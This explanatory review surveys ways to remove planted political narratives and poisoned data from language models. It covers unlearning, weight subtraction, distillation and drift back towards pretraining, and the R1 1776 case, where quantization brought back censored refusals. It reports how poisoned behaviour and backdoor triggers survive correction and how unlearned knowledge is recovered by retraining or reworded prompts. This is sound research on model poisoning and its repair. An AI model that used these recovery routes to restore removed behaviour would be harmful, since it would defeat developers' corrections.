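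Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean examples neither reinforce nor oppose. They found evidence for this in simple models but did not test it on a language model. If they are right, training on general text would do little to remove a planted narrative about a subject the text rarely mentions. Accurate reports about the same events should work better because they contradict the narrative, but a developer would have to identify the narrative before choosing them.

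Training a finished assistant on corrective documents could damage its other beliefs and preferences, just as planting false claims did. Grafting, which means training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight changes to the assistant, would limit the damage. Nutter and colleagues tested both methods on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. Its score for how decisive its preferences were fell from 67.7 to 56.8 after direct training, but only to 63.4 after grafting. A developer could use grafting to add an accurate account without repeating post-training, although Nutter and colleagues used it only to plant beliefs, not to remove them.

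### Editing the weights directly

Mechanistic editing changes one link between a subject and a fact at a time, so it could replace a false date or number. Removing a narrative would require finding all of its links, and the bushfire experiment suggests that a story of blame can remain after a false number is gone.

Another approach is to subtract a whole set of weight changes. A developer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted text, records how each weight moved, and moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

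W_edited = W − (W_copy − W)

Subtracting the changes requires examples of the narrative but not a list of its individual claims. However, the copy also learns grammar, style and true facts about the subject from its training text, so the subtraction can damage the model's knowledge of those too.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this method and five others. It found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to make the model forget much more than intended. Emphasising the relevant keywords in a question often brought back recoverable knowledge without retraining.

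### Unlearning

The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training. Instead of making the unwanted text more probable, each update makes it less probable. To protect the model's other abilities, developers usually combine this with normal training on text they want it to retain:

loss = −L_forget + αL_retain

L_forget and L_retain measure how badly the model predicts the text it should forget and the text it should retain, and α sets the weight given to L_retain. RMU, another common method, disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve its activity on other subjects.

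Both methods looked effective until Deeb and Roger retrained the models. They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after retraining

When they limited the loss of other knowledge to 5%, the rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% for every method they tested. In one test, they increased RMU's strength until accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing, but retraining still restored much of what they had tried to remove.

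The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the rate would be 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions from both scores lowers the rate to about 83%. Most of the knowledge would still be there, but the correction would be larger for a model that originally knew fewer answers.

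Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to remove that information. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, but the third, RMU, still had a high rate. Even a model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the retraining. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that experiments on claims planted by fine-tuning could make removal look easier than it would be for propaganda learned in pretraining.

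Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's performance on a subject it had supposedly unlearned. Rewording the questions or giving the model five examples sometimes raised its accuracy more than tenfold. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted such retraining better.

Unlearning did no better against planted data. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods, using every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poison. Most of the methods appeared to work on a standard test of whether a model had trained on particular examples, but a more sensitive test still found traces of the poison.

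Some methods also badly damaged the models. Reversing the training updates left the image classifier no better than guessing in one experiment, and adding random noise during further training lowered the language model's accuracy by about 10%. These were small models with unusual kinds of poison, so we can't infer from the results how much of a political narrative would survive.

### Training a fresh model on the old one's outputs

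Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In principle, a developer could use it to remove a narrative rather than only suppress it. The developer would first stop the old model from expressing the narrative, then train a new model from random weights on the old model's answers. The new model would never see the original text or inherit the weights in which the old model might still store the narrative.

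Training a new model on an old model's answers, known as distillation, would remove a narrative only if those answers were free of it. Political behaviour can spread this way. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason like its own reasoning model, R1. This version refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the original Llama would discuss.

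In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added censored answers to a distillation dataset. The new model censored its answers to 98.5% of test questions when the added answers all used the same refusal, compared with 82% when the dataset included the same number of R1's usual censored answers. A fixed refusal therefore seems easier to pass on than varied political answers. If a developer suppressed a narrative by making a model refuse, a new model distilled from it would probably also refuse, even if the narrative itself was gone.

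Distillation also takes far more compute than a brief correction, because the new model has to learn everything else from the old one. It may copy the old model's mistakes or fail to learn some of its abilities. It could also pick up the narrative through subliminal learning, though this risk is probably small if it starts from random weights.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

A correction might not last if further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper treats a model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model has to divide its limited capacity between its datasets, and it benefits most from fitting the largest one.

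Suppose a small new dataset then disturbs the model. According to their theorem, the damage to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

size of pretraining data × damage to its fit ≈ size of post-training data × damage to its fit

If the model had been trained on 1,000 times as much pretraining text as post-training text, its fit to the post-training text would worsen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two connected springs, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

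In the first of two tests of the idea, they saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, moving a model back towards an earlier point gave a lower training loss than moving it forwards, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In the second test, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given more of the first kind of training started out better but deteriorated faster, before levelling off. This effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some examples cause more reversion than others, particularly those whose answers differ most from the model's own predictions.

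These results show that fine-tuning can be easy to reverse, but they are weaker evidence that models are pulled back towards their pretraining. The second test trained the models on the opposite behaviour, so they would have changed direction with or without such a pull. The theorem also treats the model as fitting all its datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular statistical distribution for the data and did not test elasticity throughout training.

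Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on pretraining. In a simplified form of their theory, the share S of answers that show a behaviour changes in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [D − S·C₁ + (1 − S)·C₀]

D is the push from the new training data. C₁ measures how concentrated the model's probability is on a few possible next tokens when it shows the behaviour, and C₀ measures the same when it doesn't. The C₁ term pulls S down when S is high, and the C₀ term pulls it up when S is low. A model that almost always misbehaves should therefore be easy to reverse too, whichever behaviour it learned in pretraining.

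The faster relearning they observed is also hard to explain by a pull towards pretraining alone, because such a pull would leave no lasting trace of the behaviour learned in between. Their theory assumes that training on one example keeps affecting others in roughly the same relative way, which may not hold over long training. But it predicts that a correction taught in many different wordings should be harder to reverse than one taught as a stock answer.

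Even if elasticity is real, it wouldn't necessarily restore a planted narrative. The pretraining data also contains other accounts of the same events, so a model that drifted back would return to a mixture of all of them. Later training also doesn't always cause drift. Tice and colleagues' assistants behaved much the same after harmless fine-tuning as they had after post-training.

### R1 1776

The best-known attempt to correct a state's influence on a released model is R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. R1 often gave the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. According to eWeek, when users asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 repeated China's claim to Taiwan and avoided the financial question. R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

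Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 using 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The release page, *R1 1776*, says the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, using people and language models to judge whether it evaded questions or gave overly sanitised answers. The page also reports that the model did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

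Independent tests partly confirmed this. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but other models answered. R1 gave a standard answer favourable to China to 97.3% of them and refused the rest. R1 1776 did neither for any of them.

But R1 could already give fuller answers before Perplexity's training. When Naseh and colleagues made it begin its reasoning with an ordinary opening phrase, it answered 97.86% of the questions it had previously censored. DeepSeek's training had largely suppressed this knowledge without erasing it. Perplexity's training could likewise have left the censored answers in the weights.

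Rager and colleagues found evidence that R1's refusals had survived retraining, at least in a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, the model refused none of their ten groups of politically sensitive topics. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power, it refused all ten. For example, it declined to explain the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, just as the original R1 did.

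No new training had taken place, so the old refusals must have been recoverable from the corrected weights. A likely explanation is that Perplexity's training had moved some weights only slightly and quantization rounded those changes away. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the public service ran the quantized version, while the company had tested the full-precision one. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

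The correction may also have made the answers less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with the original R1 on 600 of the censored questions. One OpenAI model judged R1's answers more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and another in 58.2%, though both models could have made mistakes. One of R1 1776's uncensored answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the democracy manifesto Charter 08.

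The tests also did not measure whether R1 1776 still gives slanted answers in Chinese. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that in Chinese, R1 gave about 1.5 times as many propagandistic answers as an OpenAI model, but in English it gave no more. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 only in English, and Rager and colleagues looked for refusals rather than slanted answers. Neither group retrained R1 1776 to see whether it would relearn R1's old answers faster than a model that had never given them would learn them.

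### What a developer has to know, and what it costs

| Method | What the developer has to know | Main cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on general clean text | Nothing about the narrative | Computing time | Weakens some planted effects and misses others |
| Fine-tuning on an accurate account | The narrative and a reliable alternative | Possible errors and damage to other beliefs | Outweighed |
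| Editing individual facts | The exact claims | Work for every claim | Some claims change, but the story may remain |
| Unlearning, including subtracting weight changes | Examples of the narrative | Loss of related knowledge, or of general ability if too strong | Usually silenced |
| Distillation into a fresh model | Enough to silence the narrative in the old model | A large training run and any errors copied from the old model | Possibly erased |
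| Retraining on filtered data | Enough to find nearly all the planted text | All of training again | Erased, if the filter works |

Training on general clean text is the only method that requires no knowledge of the narrative, but it is also the least predictable. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that even a full retrain can fail, because any poisoned examples the developer has missed will plant the same behaviour in the new model. They developed an unlearning method for cases where a developer has found only some of the examples. It removed triggers more effectively than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, a few examples may reveal more about a trigger than a few articles would about a widely told political story, because a trigger produces one distinctive behaviour.

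### Is a full retrain the only fix?

DFRLab's claim is too strong if a fix means changing what users see. Without new pretraining, ordinary post-training removed most of the planted preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models, and Perplexity's further training of R1 changed its answers to thousands of questions. DFRLab is also too optimistic about retraining, which won't help if the new training text still contains the narrative.

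None of the methods tested here that use less compute than full retraining reliably erased what a model had learned in pretraining. Researchers still judge these methods against a full retrain on clean data. Distillation might be an exception, but it also requires a large training run.

Erasure matters most for hazardous knowledge, because anyone with the weights could recover it and do harm. It matters less for a political narrative, because someone who wanted an open model to promote a government's account could simply train it on that account, as Waight and colleagues did. For most developers, the greater risk is that a suppressed narrative returns by accident, as R1's refusals did after quantization. They can reduce that risk by teaching the model a well-supported alternative in varied wording, and by repeating their tests on the exact version they release, in every language it supports.
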